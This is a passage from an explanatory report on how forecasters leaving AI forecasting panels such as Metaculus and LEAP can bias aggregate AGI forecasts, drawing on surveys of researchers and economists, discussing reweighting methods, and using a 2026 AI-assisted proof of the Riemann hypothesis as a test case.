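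The general AI question gained about 100 forecasters in the year to autumn 2026, but the weight held by people who joined that year depends partly on how many earlier forecasters also updated. If exactly 100 people joined and no earlier forecaster updated, the joiners would now hold about 70% of the weight, and they could account for most of that year's shift to earlier dates. If 300 earlier forecasters also updated, with their updates spread evenly through the year, the joiners would hold about 25% and would probably account for much less of the shift. Metaculus could settle this by publishing the share of the weight held by people who joined in the past year.

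A low effective number also reduces precision less than it would if forecasters' errors were independent, because forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If every two forecasters' errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the weighted mean's error is proportional to *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*, where *n* is the effective number. Going from 1,900 equally weighted forecasters to an effective 168 would make the typical error about 3.4 times as large if errors were independent, but less than 1% larger if their correlation were 0.3.

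Nobody can yet measure the correlation between forecasters' errors on AGI dates, since none of those questions has an answer. Johnson and colleagues found strong dependence between forecasters' errors in the ECB survey. It's reasonable to expect the same on Metaculus, where people read the same news about AI and can usually see the Community Prediction before they forecast.

Experiments with resolved Metaculus questions also suggest modest losses in accuracy. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* took 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each and recalculated the aggregate without the 5 to 30 people who had the best past records. The Brier score got worse, and it also got slightly worse when the people with the worst records were removed instead. One possible reason for the second result is that new users start with a low rating, so that test may have removed mostly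 newcomers, some of whom knew something useful.

These results cover short questions and a few missing people. The same author suggests that on longer questions a crowd also has the advantage of regular updates. Ten excellent forecasters who meet for one afternoon may beat a crowd of 200 that day, but the crowd could be more accurate over the next two years.

Adding forecasters can't correct a composition effect. If sceptics leave at twice the rate of optimists, a panel of 10,000 ends up with the same bias as a panel of 100, but its forecast looks more precise.

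### When the panel decides the answer

In all the cases so far, attrition distorts the forecast but does not affect the outcome. Metaculus's general AI question, for example, resolves on whether a system meets published criteria, regardless of who is still forecasting. But the majority opinion of LEAP's panelists decides its AGI question, so attrition could also change the outcome by removing people who would have voted.

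Suppose a share *p* of the original panel believes that AGI exists. If a share *b* of the believers and a share *d* of the doubters remain, the believers have a majority when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*, so the threshold for *p* is *d* / (*b* + *d*). If both groups leave at the same rate, the threshold is 50%, as intended. If 80% of believers and 60% of doubters remain, it falls to about 43%. If those rates are reversed, it rises to about 57%. If belief on the original panel were growing by 5 points a year, the difference between these two cases would change the date of the answer by nearly three years, even with identical AI systems.

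Low turnout could have a similar effect. If 200 of a panel's 300 members answer the survey and 110 say that AGI exists, those 110 are 55% of respondents but only 37% of members. The question's answer would depend on which percentage the organisers used.

Over several decades, recruitment would matter more than departures. A panelist who is 40 in 2026 will be 64 in 2050, the median expert's forecast for the year of agreement, and would be 114 in 2100. Most voters in a late vote would be people who haven't joined yet. A panelist answering the question today therefore has to forecast AI progress, how experts will interpret the definition of AGI, and whom the Forecasting Research Institute or a successor will recruit. Two people with identical views about AI could reasonably give different dates because they expect different panels.

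This also makes accuracy harder to interpret. If the doubters leave, the remaining panelists' median date and the date the vote passes are both likely to become earlier. Because the same departures would have moved both the forecast and the outcome, a good score would be weak evidence that the panel had understood AI.

The vote is still useful because experts may disagree for years about whether a system meets a detailed definition of AGI, and a majority vote provides an answer when no test or public record can. The organisers could limit the effect of attrition by naming the voters in advance and replacing anyone who leaves with someone of the same profession and similar earlier views. Metaculus does something simpler for some of its most important questions, which it assigns to a named person or group called a Resolution Council. If a member is unavailable when the question is due to be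 resolved, Metaculus may choose a suitable replacement. The forecasters don't vote, so their leaving doesn't affect the council's decision.

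## Do those who leave hold different views about AI from those who stay?

The size of a composition effect depends on how much leavers' and stayers' views differ, and almost nobody has measured that difference for forecasts about AI.

A good test would take everyone who answered a question in one round and, after some had left, compare the leavers' forecasts from that round with the stayers'. The forecasts must be for the same question and made at about the same time, because a forecast from 2020 and one from 2023 reflect different news. The organiser should also decide in advance how long forecasters must be inactive to count as having left. Even then, the test would show only what the leavers thought before they left, whereas the error in today's aggregate depends on what they think now.

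We found no published comparison of the views of forecasters who left a multi-year AI question and those who stayed, although one may exist for a forecasting platform. The closest evidence comes from 49 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2016 and 2019.

### AI researchers who answered twice

In 2016, a survey asked machine-learning researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received 84 replies (24%) and, after exclusions, could match 49 people to their 2016 answers. Those 49 saw the same definition and the same form of question both times.

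| | All 2016 respondents, in 2016 | The 49, in 2016 | The 49, in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of arrival by then | 2032 | 2037 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2058 | 2062 | 2076 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2106 | 2105 | 2134 |
| Chance of arrival by 2030 | 7.1% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Chance of arrival by 2050 | 38.4% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

The first two columns are the closest available substitute for the test. In 2016, the people who later came back gave a median date of 2062, four years later than the full group's 2058. Both medians come from 2016 answers, so the gap reflects who returned rather than anyone changing their mind. The difference was larger for early dates, with the 49 who returned giving less than half the full group's probability of arrival by 2030. The shift in the median would therefore understate the effect of attrition for a reader who mainly wanted to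 know the chance of AI arriving soon.

The full group includes the 49, so the gap between them and everyone else must have been slightly more than four years. If the aggregate behaved like a simple mean and all 352 had answered the question, the other 303 would have averaged slightly over 2057. But 35 of those 303 were not leavers, since they replied in 2019 and then dropped out of the matching.

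A gap this small could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, but they found that even the much larger change in the 49 people's own forecasts, from 2062 to 2076, was not statistically significant.

They also asked how good or bad the technology would be for humanity, and 68 people answered in both years. On a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), those 68 averaged 0.48 in 2016, compared with 0.52 for all respondents. The people who came back therefore seem to have been about as hopeful about the technology as respondents overall, even if they expected it to arrive slightly later.

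The clearest difference between the two groups was where they had studied. Among those who didn't reply in 2019, 29% had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. Researchers who studied in Asia tend to expect advanced AI sooner. In a 2023 survey described below, they expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. If the same was true in 2016, the shortage of Asian graduates would explain a little over one year of the four-year gap. It could explain more, because Zhang and colleagues found that Asian graduates' timelines in 2019 were about half as long as North American graduates', though they warn that this result isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues considered all the recorded traits together, none significantly predicted who replied.

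### How the returners' dates moved

The 14-year shift between 2016 and 2019 came almost entirely from the 22 of the 49 people who were asked how likely the technology was to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Their median for 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, even though that period ended three years later in the 2019 survey. The other 27 were asked how many years it would take for the technology to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Their median answer for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moved the date from about 2063 to about 2059. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two groups separately, only the change among the 22 was significant.

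The change among the 49 therefore doesn't show that AI researchers in general became more sceptical in those years. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample in 2019, whose date for a 50% chance was 2060, only two years later than the 2016 figure. The new sample was asked about a somewhat easier standard, which may have hidden some movement towards later dates. Nobody knows whether the views of the people who didn't come back had changed like those of the 49, like those of the new sample, or in some other way.

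These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate ChatGPT and nearly all of the progress that AI forecasters argue about today.

### Later surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included a second attempt at a matched panel. Zach Stein-Perlman, Katja Grace and others contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before. The write-up reports results for a new sample of 738 researchers but omits how many earlier respondents took part again, what they forecast, and how their first answers compared with those of people who didn't return.

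According to one reply in the comments on *2022 ai expert survey results*, a forum post about the survey, the team had no data on selection bias and no obvious way to measure it. That is true of people who never answer a survey, but those who answer once and then stop are easier to study because their first answers are on file.

The main series of surveys has avoided attrition by drawing a new sample each time, though the group can still change as the field grows and different people choose to reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. (The 2016 figure differs from the 2058 above because the paper combined the answers in another way.) Grace and colleagues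 checked whether recruiting from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, had changed the group's views, and found that researchers from the original two had very similar views to the full sample. Surveys that draw new samples can't show whether any individual researcher changed their mind.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. At least 137 of them (81%) answered the institute's closing survey. The others, at most 32 people, are the closest group to leavers in the tournament's results on AI, which Hadshar wrote up with the institute. They did not necessarily drop out, because someone could have forecast until the last day and then ignored the survey.

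One question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. For 2050, the median superforecaster gave 20.5% among everyone who forecast and 21% among those who also answered the closing survey. The median expert gave 45.5% in both cases. These small differences are almost no evidence that those who skipped the closing survey held similar views to the rest, because at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the question, and leaving out those who skipped the survey removed only about one person from each group, which rarely moves a median much.

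Forecasters also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, which would probably require transformative AI. The median was 19% among all experts and 16.9% among those who answered the closing survey, though the second figure comes from only ten people. The experts who didn't answer the closing survey therefore probably tended to give higher probabilities.

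The same question produced a bigger difference between people who had forecast it during the tournament and people who hadn't. The closing survey put it to all the experts who responded, and the median among 58 of them was 10%, compared with 16.9% among the ten. ChatGPT came out while the closing survey was open, which should have raised the answers if it had any effect. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion with other forecasters, which may explain part of the gap. But the experts who took on this question in the tournament may have been those who already thought explosive growth was plausible. Superforecasters' medians were almost the same, at 2.75% and 3%. A count of leavers wouldn't show this kind of gap, just as it wouldn't show the questions that some LEAP panelists waive.

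### Who volunteers for an AI panel

There is much better evidence on who joins a panel than on who leaves one. Murphy and colleagues compared the experts LEAP invited with those who answered its first survey. The share with ties to effective altruism was 14% among invited experts and 28% among respondents. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the best ways to use resources to improve the world, and some of its members work on risks from AI. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Respondents were also slightly younger, with an average age of 37 instead of 40, and a larger share lived in North America.

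If these shares are taken at face value, an invited expert with ties to effective altruism was about 2.4 times as likely to respond as one without, and an employee of a top lab was about 40% as likely as someone elsewhere. Both ratios are approximate because some respondents came from later invitations and referrals. The definition of a tie is also broad. It includes anyone whose employer has received funding from the movement and anyone who works on AI safety, so it measures professional interest in AI risk as much as personal belief.

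The imbalance didn't distort LEAP's published forecasts much, since weighting the respondents to match the invited group left the main results unchanged.

One-off surveys of AI researchers have some of the same gaps. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But there was little sign that people preoccupied with advanced AI dominated the responses, since only 7.6% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

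The difference from LEAP may come from how much commitment each project required. The 2023 survey took about 16 minutes, paid $50 and had a deliberately vague invitation. LEAP's organizers wanted experts to commit to a survey every month, and someone with only a mild interest in AI forecasting has little reason to agree to that. If so, the longer the commitment, the more a project's first round will consist of people who already care about the subject. The two projects also invited different kinds of people, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

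Most people invited to take a survey never respond, even when it is short. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives response rates of 15% for the 2023 survey and 4% for a similar survey by another team. Far more invitees miss the first round of these projects than drop out later.

### Why joining and staying can differ

Whatever keeps people from joining could make those who do join either more or less likely to leave. If lab employees are too busy to sign up, those who sign up anyway may be the first to leave, for the same reason. But they may also be more likely to stay, because signing up despite a busy schedule suggests commitment.

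Suppose a panel invites 100 lab employees and 100 academics. Only the ten keenest lab employees join, because the others have no time. Thirty academics join, but only ten are keen and the other twenty are mildly curious. A year later, those twenty have lost interest and everyone else is still answering. The panel has lost two-thirds of its academics and none of its lab employees, even though the lab employees were much less likely to join. LEAP's superforecasters may be a real example of this, since they had already come through a long tournament.

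The 2016 survey of AI researchers shows that the two kinds of selection can differ. Murphy and colleagues note that the people who answered that survey had fewer citations than those who didn't. Among those who had answered, however, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference in average citations between those who replied again in 2019 (2,687) and those who didn't (2,729). Citation counts vary so widely that these averages could hide a difference of well over a thousand, but there is no sign that the most prominent researchers were especially likely to leave.

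LEAP's recruitment figures therefore suggest which groups to watch, but they can't show which of them will leave.

### Three predictions about whose views are lost

People who find AI fascinating may be more likely to stay because they are more likely to enjoy forecasting it every month. LEAP's recruitment suggests that people with a strong prior interest are also the most likely to sign up. If they also expect AI to advance quickly, the aggregate forecast will move towards earlier dates as others leave. But people who are interested in AI, people who expect it soon and people who think it will be good are often different people. Many people with ties to effective altruism, for example, are interested in AI because they think it could be disastrous. If they stayed while others left, the panel's forecasts could shift towards AI arriving sooner and having worse results.

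Another possibility is that sceptics stay to argue. People who think AI is overhyped have a reason to keep recording a dissenting forecast, while those who agree with the headlines may feel that others are already making their case. The aggregate would then drift towards later dates. The 49 researchers fit this prediction, since they began with later dates than the full group. But they came back in 2019, when expecting human-level AI in the 2060s was common in the field. A sceptic in 2026 has seen AI pass one milestone after another, and might be more tempted to leave quietly than to keep arguing.

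The third prediction is that busy insiders leave first. Industry experts had the lowest retention of any profession over LEAP's first three waves, but the differences between professions are based on too few people to be firm evidence.

The effect of losing insiders on the aggregate forecast depends on what they believe. Murphy and colleagues note that the leaders of top AI labs predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, while most of LEAP's experts expected slower progress. If ordinary lab employees agree with their leaders, losing them would shift the aggregate toward later dates. However, LEAP's industry experts gave forecasts similar to those of experts in other professions. This may be because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the industry average is weak evidence of what people inside the labs believe.

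It's also possible that people with strong views in either direction stay while those in the middle leave. The average view might not change, but the remaining panel would be more divided than the original group.

Current evidence suggests that insiders are the group most clearly missing from AI panels, but mainly because they never joined. The only direct comparison of the views of those who leave and those who stay weakly suggests that forecasters who gave early dates were more likely to leave. It covers 49 people and a period before modern AI, so it would be a poor basis for adjusting any current forecast.

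### Data that would separate them

A drift in the aggregate forecast isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because stubborn sceptics and departing insiders could both make the forecast date later. The table shows what an organiser with individual records could look for instead. It assumes that enthusiasts and insiders expect AI sooner than other people do.

| Explanation | Leavers' first forecasts, compared with stayers' | Further evidence to look for |
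|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts stay | Later dates | Leavers had thought less about AI before they joined |
| Sceptics stay to argue | Earlier dates | The gap remains among people with the same kind of employer |
| Busy insiders leave first | Earlier dates | The gap mostly disappears among people with the same kind of employer |
| The middle leaves | Similar average, narrower spread | Leavers started closer to the median |

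The Forecasting Research Institute already has most of the data it would need to test whether forecasters who leave hold different views about AI from those who stay. In LEAP's first wave, panelists gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the average expert put 23% on rapid progress. The institute knows which 264 experts and superforecasters completed both that wave and the eighth, and at most 135 others completed the first. It could compare the two groups' original answers. If individual probabilities typically vary by about 20 percentage points around the average, groups of that size would give it an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 6 points. It could miss a smaller gap, but a smaller gap would also shift the panel's average less. With a third of the panel gone, a 6-point gap between leavers and stayers would shift the average by 2 points.

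The institute also records where panelists work, which would help to separate insiders from people who expect fast progress. LEAP's written explanations could help identify sceptics who stay in order to argue, because their explanations should be longer or more combative than those of others who stay. Interest in AI is harder to measure after the fact, but the institute could easily ask new members the 2023 survey's question about how much thought they had given to the subject.

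Metaculus could run a similar test over a longer period. For example, it could look at everyone who made or updated a forecast on the general AI question in the last three months of 2021, and compare the forecasts of those who have updated or reaffirmed since with the forecasts of those who haven't. The three-month window would keep differences in the news from distorting the comparison. Repeating the test for later years would show whether the same kind of forecaster keeps leaving, or whether sceptics stayed while progress seemed slow and left once it sped up.

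## Are those who leave less accurate?

Losing forecasters would do less harm, and might even help, if most of those who left were poor forecasters. Testing this requires questions with known answers, and no question about the arrival of AGI has a known answer yet. The most detailed evidence comes from people who forecast the US economy.

### US economic forecasters

Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, compared leavers with everyone else in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using the 96 quarterly surveys from 1991 to 2014. Clements counted people as leavers if they missed the next eight surveys (two years) after answering one. About 39 people answered a typical survey, and an average of 1.4 of them then left, for a total of about 130 departures.

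Forecasters gave single figures for GDP growth and inflation, both for the current quarter and for the same quarter a year later. They also assigned probabilities to ranges for the current year's growth and inflation. Clements scored the single figures by squared error and the distributions by the ranked probability score, which penalises probability more heavily the further it lies from the correct range. Lower scores are better on both measures.

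The comparison was a regression:

score of forecaster *i* in survey *t* = α*ₜ* + β × *d* + unexplained remainder

Here *d* is 1 if survey *t* was the forecaster's last and 0 otherwise. The term α has a separate value for each survey and accounts for how hard the economy was to forecast at the time. Without it, if many forecasters left during a recession, leavers would look inaccurate just because everyone was forecasting badly. If exactly one person left after each survey, β would be the average gap between that person's final score and the mean score of the others who answered the same survey.

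With so few leavers, a handful of very inaccurate forecasts could produce a large β by chance. Clements therefore ran a bootstrap simulation. It gave each respondent a score drawn at random from the actual scores in the same survey, without changing who left or when, and then estimated β again. Repeating this 1,000 times showed how large β tends to be when leavers are as accurate as everyone else.

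| Single-figure forecast | Others' average squared error | Leavers' extra error | Simulations with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, current quarter | 0.169 | 0.088 | 1.4% |
| Growth, a year ahead | 0.320 | 0.058 | 4.7% |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.093 | 0.016 | 19.9% |
| Inflation, a year ahead | 0.110 | −0.008 | 61.0% |

Leavers' last forecasts of current growth had a squared error about 50% higher than other forecasters'. Their typical miss was about 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for the others. The gap was weaker for year-ahead growth forecasts, and there was no clear gap for inflation forecasts.

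The distributions gave nearly the opposite result. Leavers' growth distributions were worse only in third-quarter surveys, but their inflation distributions were worse in every quarter except the first, by 0.07 to 0.17 on a base of 0.22.

### Poor forecasters or poor last forecasts?

A leaver's final forecast can be worse than other people's either because that person was always a below-average forecaster or because an ordinary forecaster did badly at the end. Clements separated the two by including an individual fixed effect in the regression, which gives each forecaster a personal average. β then measures how much worse the last forecast was than that person's usual standard.

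Suppose the average score is 0.22. One leaver scored about 0.32 in every survey, while another scored 0.22 for years and then 0.32 in their final survey. In the first regression, both count as 0.10 worse than the others. Adding individual fixed effects removes the first leaver's gap but not the second's.

When Clements made this change, the gap in inflation distributions disappeared. This suggests that the people who left had always been somewhat worse at these distributions than those who stayed. There is no sign that their accuracy declined before they left. Clements also cautions that fixed effects can make the estimates less precise, because they discard the differences between people.

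The gap in current growth forecasts remained, at 0.063, so those last forecasts were worse than the same people's earlier ones. But in a version without fixed effects that allowed a forecaster's errors to persist from one survey to the next, the gap shrank to 0.043 and was no longer statistically significant, so the finding is suggestive at best.

When Clements treated the last two surveys as the leaving period, the extra error in current growth forecasts fell to 0.041, about half of the 0.088 for the last survey alone. The next-to-last forecasts must therefore have been about as good as other people's. Forecasters who had decided to leave and rushed their final survey would produce this pattern, and Clements mentions reduced effort as a possible explanation. For current-quarter inflation, however, the gap became significant only when Clements included the earlier survey, which doesn't fit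 a last-minute drop in effort.

There is less reason to think that people left because of bad results. The survey's respondents are anonymous, so a poor forecast doesn't hurt their reputation unless they publish similar numbers elsewhere under their own names.

Leavers' last distributions were also wider than other forecasters' in some quarters. In third-quarter surveys, their variance was about 45% higher for both growth and inflation. These individual records give some support to the idea that less certain forecasters are more likely to stop.

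Replacing leavers doesn't immediately restore accuracy, because newcomers' inflation distributions were less accurate than those of experienced forecasters. Assuming this disadvantage halved with each survey they answered, their first distribution was worse by about 0.09, again on a base of roughly 0.22. Newcomers were no worse at forecasting growth, and the evidence on inflation was weaker with individual fixed effects. A panel with high turnover could still lose some accuracy even if its weakest members were the ones leaving, because it would always include beginners.

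None of these gaps would have made much difference to the survey in any one quarter. Leavers were less than 4% of respondents, so if their last growth forecasts had been as good as everyone else's, the average squared error would have been less than 2% lower.

### Participation and error in the European survey

The ECB's survey of euro-area forecasters shows a similar pattern. Johnson and colleagues found that forecasters who took part in a larger share of quarters made smaller errors, and concluded that participation is probably not random.

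This is weaker evidence about leavers, because a forecaster with a low participation rate may have left early, joined late or kept skipping rounds. Comparisons of overall error can also mislead when people answered in different quarters. A forecaster who took part mainly in 2008 and 2022 would have large errors even if they were skilled. Clements's regression avoids this problem by comparing people only within the same survey.

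### Activity in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project was a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Its volunteers forecast geopolitical events, such as whether a president would leave office by a given date, and could update their forecasts whenever they liked. Half the questions lasted less than 81 days.

The main analysis in *Small steps to accuracy*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, covers 515 of these forecasters and 481 questions. It repeatedly split each person's questions into two random halves and used how the person updated in one half to predict their accuracy in the other. It measured accuracy with a Brier score on a scale from 0 to 2, double the scale used for Metaculus above.

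People who updated more often were more accurate. An untrained forecaster with average habits had a predicted score of 0.36. At 2.8 forecasts per question, one standard deviation above the average frequency, the predicted score improved to 0.33. At 1.1 forecasts per question, where the forecaster hardly ever returned to update, it worsened to 0.39.

Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no more accurate than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much more accurate. How often people updated was the best predictor of that final accuracy. So the people who rarely came back started out as accurate as everyone else, then fell behind as the news changed.

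People who changed their forecasts in small steps tended to have more accurate first forecasts, probably because they had less to correct. Re-entering the same number was slightly associated with worse accuracy, so pressing the reaffirm button on Metaculus shows that a forecast is current but is not good evidence that it is accurate.

These are associations, since nobody assigned people to update often. Frequent updaters also knew more about politics, were more open-minded and looked at more information. Someone without those traits might gain less from returning every week.

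Forecasters in the study by Atanasov and colleagues could choose whether to return for each of the four seasons. The analysis pooled those who took part in one season with those who took part in several, so it did not compare people who dropped out with people who stayed. It also required people to have updated on at least ten questions, which excludes anyone who tried a few and gave up, although the results held in a broader sample.

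A more direct test would compare the first-season forecasts of people who returned with those of people who didn't, but good scores may have caused some people to stay. After each season, the project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and invited them to work in teams the next season, which gave them a strong reason to come back.

### Skill and staleness

The tournament carried each forecast forward daily until the forecaster changed it, so it kept scoring the original forecast of anyone who forecast once and left. Low accuracy for these people can mean that they lacked skill or that their forecasts became outdated.

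For example, Ana gives a 60% chance that an event will happen by the end of the year, and never returns. Ben starts at 40% and moves to 95% after three months, when news makes the event very likely. The event happens. On the scale from 0 to 1, Ana scores 0.16 throughout. Ben scores 0.36 for three months and almost zero for nine, an average of about 0.09. Ben has the better record for the year, but Ana's forecast was much more accurate during the only period when both were paying attention.

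The sensible conclusion is that Ana's old forecast had gone out of date. An organiser who instead concluded that she was a poor forecaster would be glad to lose her, even though it would be very useful to know what she thought after the news.

Clements's results avoid this problem because every forecast in the survey was new when Clements scored it. They show a small, inconsistent gap in accuracy between leavers and others. The gap between active and inactive people was clearer in the Good Judgment Project, where old forecasts kept counting, and it arose after the first forecast. Together, the results suggest that leavers seem inaccurate more because their forecasts are stale than because they lack skill, though the two studies cover different people and kinds of question.

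The same confusion affects a debate about whether Metaculus's best forecasters can beat its crowd. The Metaculus employee who recalculated the aggregate without the best forecasters also calculated it from those forecasters alone. These groups had 5 to 30 members, chosen by their records before each question opened. The top five did worse than everyone else combined. Groups of 20 or more did better than everyone else combined on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no group clearly beat the full crowd.

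The result suggests that many ordinary forecasters know more than a few excellent ones, but recency weighting may explain part of it. One commenter asked whether it could explain the whole result, since the best forecasters may often have had old forecasts standing while someone in the crowd had always just updated. The employee agreed that this was probably a sizeable part of it but had no ready way to measure how much. A fairer test, proposed in the same discussion, would look only at moments when many people had updated within the past few days and compare the best of them with the whole group.

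Even the records used to choose the best forecasters reflected activity as well as skill. They depended on points earned relative to other users, and forecasters who joined a question late usually earned fewer points, even if their forecasts were good.

### Questions with no scores

A question about AGI may stay open for decades, and until it resolves, nobody can leave because of a bad score on it. This removes one of the reasons weak forecasters drop out, though bad scores could still have an indirect effect if people who do badly on short questions abandon the whole platform.

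Any difference in skill may also shrink as the horizon lengthens. In Clements's figures, leavers' squared error was 52% higher than other forecasters' for growth in the current quarter but only 18% higher for growth a year ahead. Two horizons are far too few to establish a trend, and forecasting AGI is a different kind of task. Still, the current-quarter gap is weak evidence of a gap over thirty years.

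Outdated forecasts should be a more serious problem on long-running AI questions, because the Good Judgment Project's inactive forecasters fell behind even on questions that typically lasted less than three months. A badly outdated AI forecast from 2020 may have come from someone who was among the best-informed people on Metaculus at the time.

People who left LEAP probably have weaker forecasting records overall than those who stayed, because superforecasters, who qualified through their accuracy, had the highest retention. This doesn't affect the published medians much, since LEAP reports experts and superforecasters separately. Most experts had no comparable record when they joined.

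Atanasov and colleagues suggest that updating habits could substitute for a track record on questions that resolve far in the future, such as those about disruptive technologies. Update size is more promising than update frequency for judging leavers, because it predicted the quality of first forecasts. Frequency is harder to use because leaving lowers it. An organiser would have to count only the updates people made while still active, and many leavers on Metaculus may have forecast just once.

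### The Millennium Prize question as a test

Some AI questions resolve early enough to test whether forecasters who leave are less accurate. In the second wave of LEAP (2025), panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven famous mathematics problems. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040.

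On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof-checking software and its mathematical library, independently verified it the next day. In September, OpenAI had also announced a solution to another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

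The question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute's decision, as superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, so the panelists who gave high probabilities have not necessarily won. The Clay Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require that at least two years pass after a solution appears in a qualifying outlet and that mathematicians generally accept it. The two years may not have started, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out as about 17 million lines of code without an explanatory paper, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

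The Clay Mathematics Institute seems in no hurry to award a prize for the proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, welcomes the proof as a moment of enormous historic significance, but defends the slow pace of the institute's evaluations and awards no prize. The Poincaré conjecture, the only problem for which the institute has recognised a solution so far, took about seven years from the first papers to the award. A similar wait would end in about 2033.

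| Forecast date | Median expert | Mayland | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | – | 2% | No, because neither 2026 solution can meet the two-year rule in time |
| 2030 | 20.4% | 40% | Uncertain |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% | Probably yes |

A panelist who gave 40% for 2027, expecting AI to produce a proof by then, was right about AI but will get a bad score. Mayland gave 2% because he had read the rules. Reading the rules is a forecasting skill, but it is weak evidence of who understands AI progress. Scoring everyone on whether a proof existed by 2027 would also be unfair, because it would penalize people who answered the question as written. The panelists' written explanations could help show who had taken the two-year rule into account.

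Once a question has been answered, the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the Wave 2 forecasts of people who still take part with those of people who have stopped. All of them answered within the same four weeks, so staleness would hardly affect the comparison. But a single answer would be weak evidence. Suppose stayers had averaged 60% for 2040, leavers had averaged 45%, and the answer is yes. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be the better guide should now give the stayers' forecast a 57% chance of being better.

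Adding more questions about AI capabilities would help less than one might expect. If AI advances faster than most people expected, optimistic forecasters will score well on nearly all of these questions for the same reason. Forecasters who left could then appear less accurate only because they were more sceptical about AI during a period of unexpectedly fast progress.

A better test would include questions on which optimism could make forecasts less accurate. LEAP's first wave included a question about the share of US ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027. The median expert forecast was 7.3%, while Mayland forecast 2.2% because he expected regulation and manufacturing to slow the rollout. Someone who is simply enthusiastic about AI might do well on the mathematics question and badly on this one, so doing better on both would be stronger evidence of a group's skill.

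A similar Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), has a longer history. It opened in August 2020, and by November 2025 it had 230 forecasters and an aggregate forecast of 38%. It may resolve differently from LEAP's question, because Alpöge guided the search for the proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People could reasonably disagree about whether AI solved the problem or helped a mathematician solve it.

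Many of the early forecasters may have left over the five years, so once the question resolves, Metaculus could compare the accuracy of early forecasts by those who left and those who stayed. Scoring everyone's latest forecast instead would mostly favor forecasters who were still active in 2026 and had seen that year's news.

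## What can reweighting the remaining forecasters repair?

Reweighting gives more weight to the remaining forecasters who most resemble those who left. It works if the missing forecasts are missing at random, so it can't correct for changes of mind among those who left that similar remaining forecasters didn't share.

### Inverse-probability weighting

The most direct method is inverse-probability weighting. The organiser uses the records to estimate each person's chance of staying, divides one by that chance to get a weight, and takes the weighted mean or median of the remaining forecasters' current forecasts.

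In the example of 100 forecasters, 40 of the 50 optimists stayed, so an optimist's chance of staying was 0.8 and each remaining optimist gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Only 20 of the 50 sceptics stayed, so each remaining sceptic gets a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5. Each group now counts as 50 people. Since the optimists say 70% and the sceptics 30%, weighting lowers the mean from 56.7% to 50%, the same as the mean view of all 100. It also lowers the median from 70% to 50%.

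Real panels rarely divide into two groups, so an organiser would usually estimate each person's probability of staying with a logistic regression, a statistical model that combines several facts about the person, such as profession and last year's forecast. The rest of the method is the same.

### Changes of mind that nobody recorded

Reweighting gives the correct mean of 50% only because the sceptics who left had changed their minds as much as those who stayed, from 20% to 30%. If the 30 who left still believed 20%, the true mean would be 47%, but the weighted mean would still be 50% because the records would be the same. The 3-point error is the 10-point gap between the sceptics who left and those who stayed, multiplied by the 30% of the panel who left.

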